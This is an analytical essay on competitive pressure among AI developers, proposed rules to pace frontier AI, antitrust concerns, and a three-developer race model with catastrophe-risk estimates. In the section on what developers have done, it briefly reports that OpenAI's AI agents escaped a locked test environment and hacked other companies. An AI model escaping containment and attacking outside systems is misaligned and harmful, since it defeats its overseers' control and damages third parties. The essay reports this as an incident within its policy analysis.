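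Critics suspect that some companies want rules for this reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require companies with the most advanced models to carry out risk assessments, allow outside testing and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. It would also limit the use of AI to improve AI, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he had already suggested in September that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which helped start the debate, was "orchestrated".

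Anthropic could gain from such a law. It already works with embedded evaluators, so requiring them would cost its rivals more than it costs Anthropic. But the proposed limits would restrict companies that advance the frontier, including Anthropic, more than those that follow. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with no AI models to sell, also backs the risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, though it thinks the plan as a whole is too weak. A company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public, so Anthropic's motives don't settle whether the law is a good one. They are a good reason to let someone else write the details. Noah (2026) takes roughly this position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*.

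Sacks's other objection is that rivals who agree to slow down would form a "cartel". He told developers to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. The same danger exists for companies that deploy AI. If ten insurers agreed not to launch an assistant before July, customers would wait longer for something useful and no insurer would have to worry about being late. An agreement on prices would be even worse. Agreeing that every assistant must pass the same test would still let them compete to pass it first and to offer the best service.

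American law leaves some room for safety standards. Government guidance is to weigh the benefits of qualifying joint work on standards against the harm to competition, not to ban it outright. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, also co-leads the White House's AI task force. This may reassure companies that meet to discuss safety, but it doesn't exempt them from the law. A regulator's rule is safer in this respect than a private agreement, because outsiders can read it and object.

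### A race between three developers

AI developers are the hardest test of whether one company can be careful alone, because they may expect a huge prize for arriving first and some fear a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, warns that competition can lead developers to put speed ahead of testing and risk reduction. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Because AI changes quickly and evidence about its dangers arrives slowly, governments may choose the wrong rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures remained voluntary.

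*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three AI developers. Each uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and decides how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. The race runs from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Devoting more computing power to capability gets a developer there sooner but leaves less time for safety research to make each stage less dangerous. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all three hoped to gain.

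Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. A developer that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Gan asks how much danger one more month of delay would have to remove before a developer accepted it. Danger here means cumulative hazard, H, which adds up over the whole race. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of about 1.39 means a 75% chance. A racing developer accepts the month only if it removes at least

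Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the developers' total possible gain. With three developers, r of 0.25%, κ of 0.075 and π of a half, each month saved is worth 2.75% to a developer, almost all of it from better odds of winning. Because each developer counts only its own third of the benefit from a safer race, it would accept a month's delay only for a hazard reduction three times as large, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule that slowed all three equally, their odds would stay the same and the benefit to everyone would count, so a reduction of 0.25% would justify the delay.

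This table shows what happens in the main version of the model.

| What the developers do | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06% for that developer, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule delays all three by up to 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| All three choose freely, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 12% |
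| A common rule has no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

A developer that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what the unlimited rule would and gives up most of its chance of the prize. Its rivals slow somewhat but have no reason to match it.

In the model, audits are less effective than a limit on speed. If every developer raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%. Developers would respond by increasing research from 50% to 75%, which offsets part of the gain. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, at best, to lower the risk without slowing the race.

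These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, not from data. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on research and chooses κ to produce that share, so the model isn't evidence that the prize matters this much. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule still cuts it to about 4%, but the prize accounts for less than half of the gap on average. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers spend half their computing power on research. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give typical estimates of 5 to 10%, although those don't assume a race at full speed.

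The model's results also depend on safety research continuing to make later systems safer. Without that, slowing down would only expose people to danger for longer. 0.06% is close to stopping research altogether for several years, which no government has seriously tried to enforce. The 12-month rule is easier to imagine, but it leaves a risk that few people would accept. The comparison between restraint by one developer and restraint by all is probably a more lasting lesson than any of the percentages.

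### What developers have done

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It doesn't commit anyone to slow down, so the signatories gave up little by signing.

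Some companies have paused despite competition, though OpenAI did so after an accident. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

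Without a law requiring it, Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days for the proposed law.

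*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much these measures would slow progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses one of the project's models to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
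|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI research becomes fully automatic about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Longer wait for every new model | About 2 months later for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days later for a wait of 60 days |

Delaying the training run changes little because research continues in the meantime. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model, but researchers can still use the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is a little too low. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants developers to stop.

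### Can only the leaders afford it?

Anthropic's delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But the shares had fallen the week before, and Amodei announced his proposed law at the same time. A few hours of trading in one company's shares isn't enough for an event study to separate these influences.

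The delay may also have set Anthropic back very little. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks is a long time in a training schedule but matters little to research that never stopped. If so, Anthropic has shown that a developer can keep up with its rivals while taking precautions that barely slow its research, but not that it could do so after halting research for six months while they continued.

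Governments have imposed more disruptive delays. In 2026, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI still released a stronger model in September, and Anthropic later sold shares to the public. Both companies survived the interruptions, although it helped that officials had also restrained each one's closest rival.

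A leader has more room to wait. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week halt uses up half its lead. A company that is three months behind would fall four and a half months behind with the same halt, and might lose investors or staff. Gan's model can't test this because its three developers start at the same point. The laboratory race described earlier gave only weak evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind.

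Amodei also claims that leaders can make caution worthwhile by setting an example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become more interested in these practices. He admits that this "Race to the Top" works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz worries that candidates praise a practice partly because they want the job. Whether or not the praise is sincere, a company can copy a popular safety practice without slowing down.

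Our insurer is in an easier position than a developer because it gains little from launching first. In Gan's model, removing the prize for speed eliminates most of the haste, even when developers still make their own choices. An insurer that believes it is in a winner-takes-all race may therefore be giving up caution unnecessarily. The harm to the other driver would remain, since a smaller prize for speed doesn't make the insurer pay for that harm.
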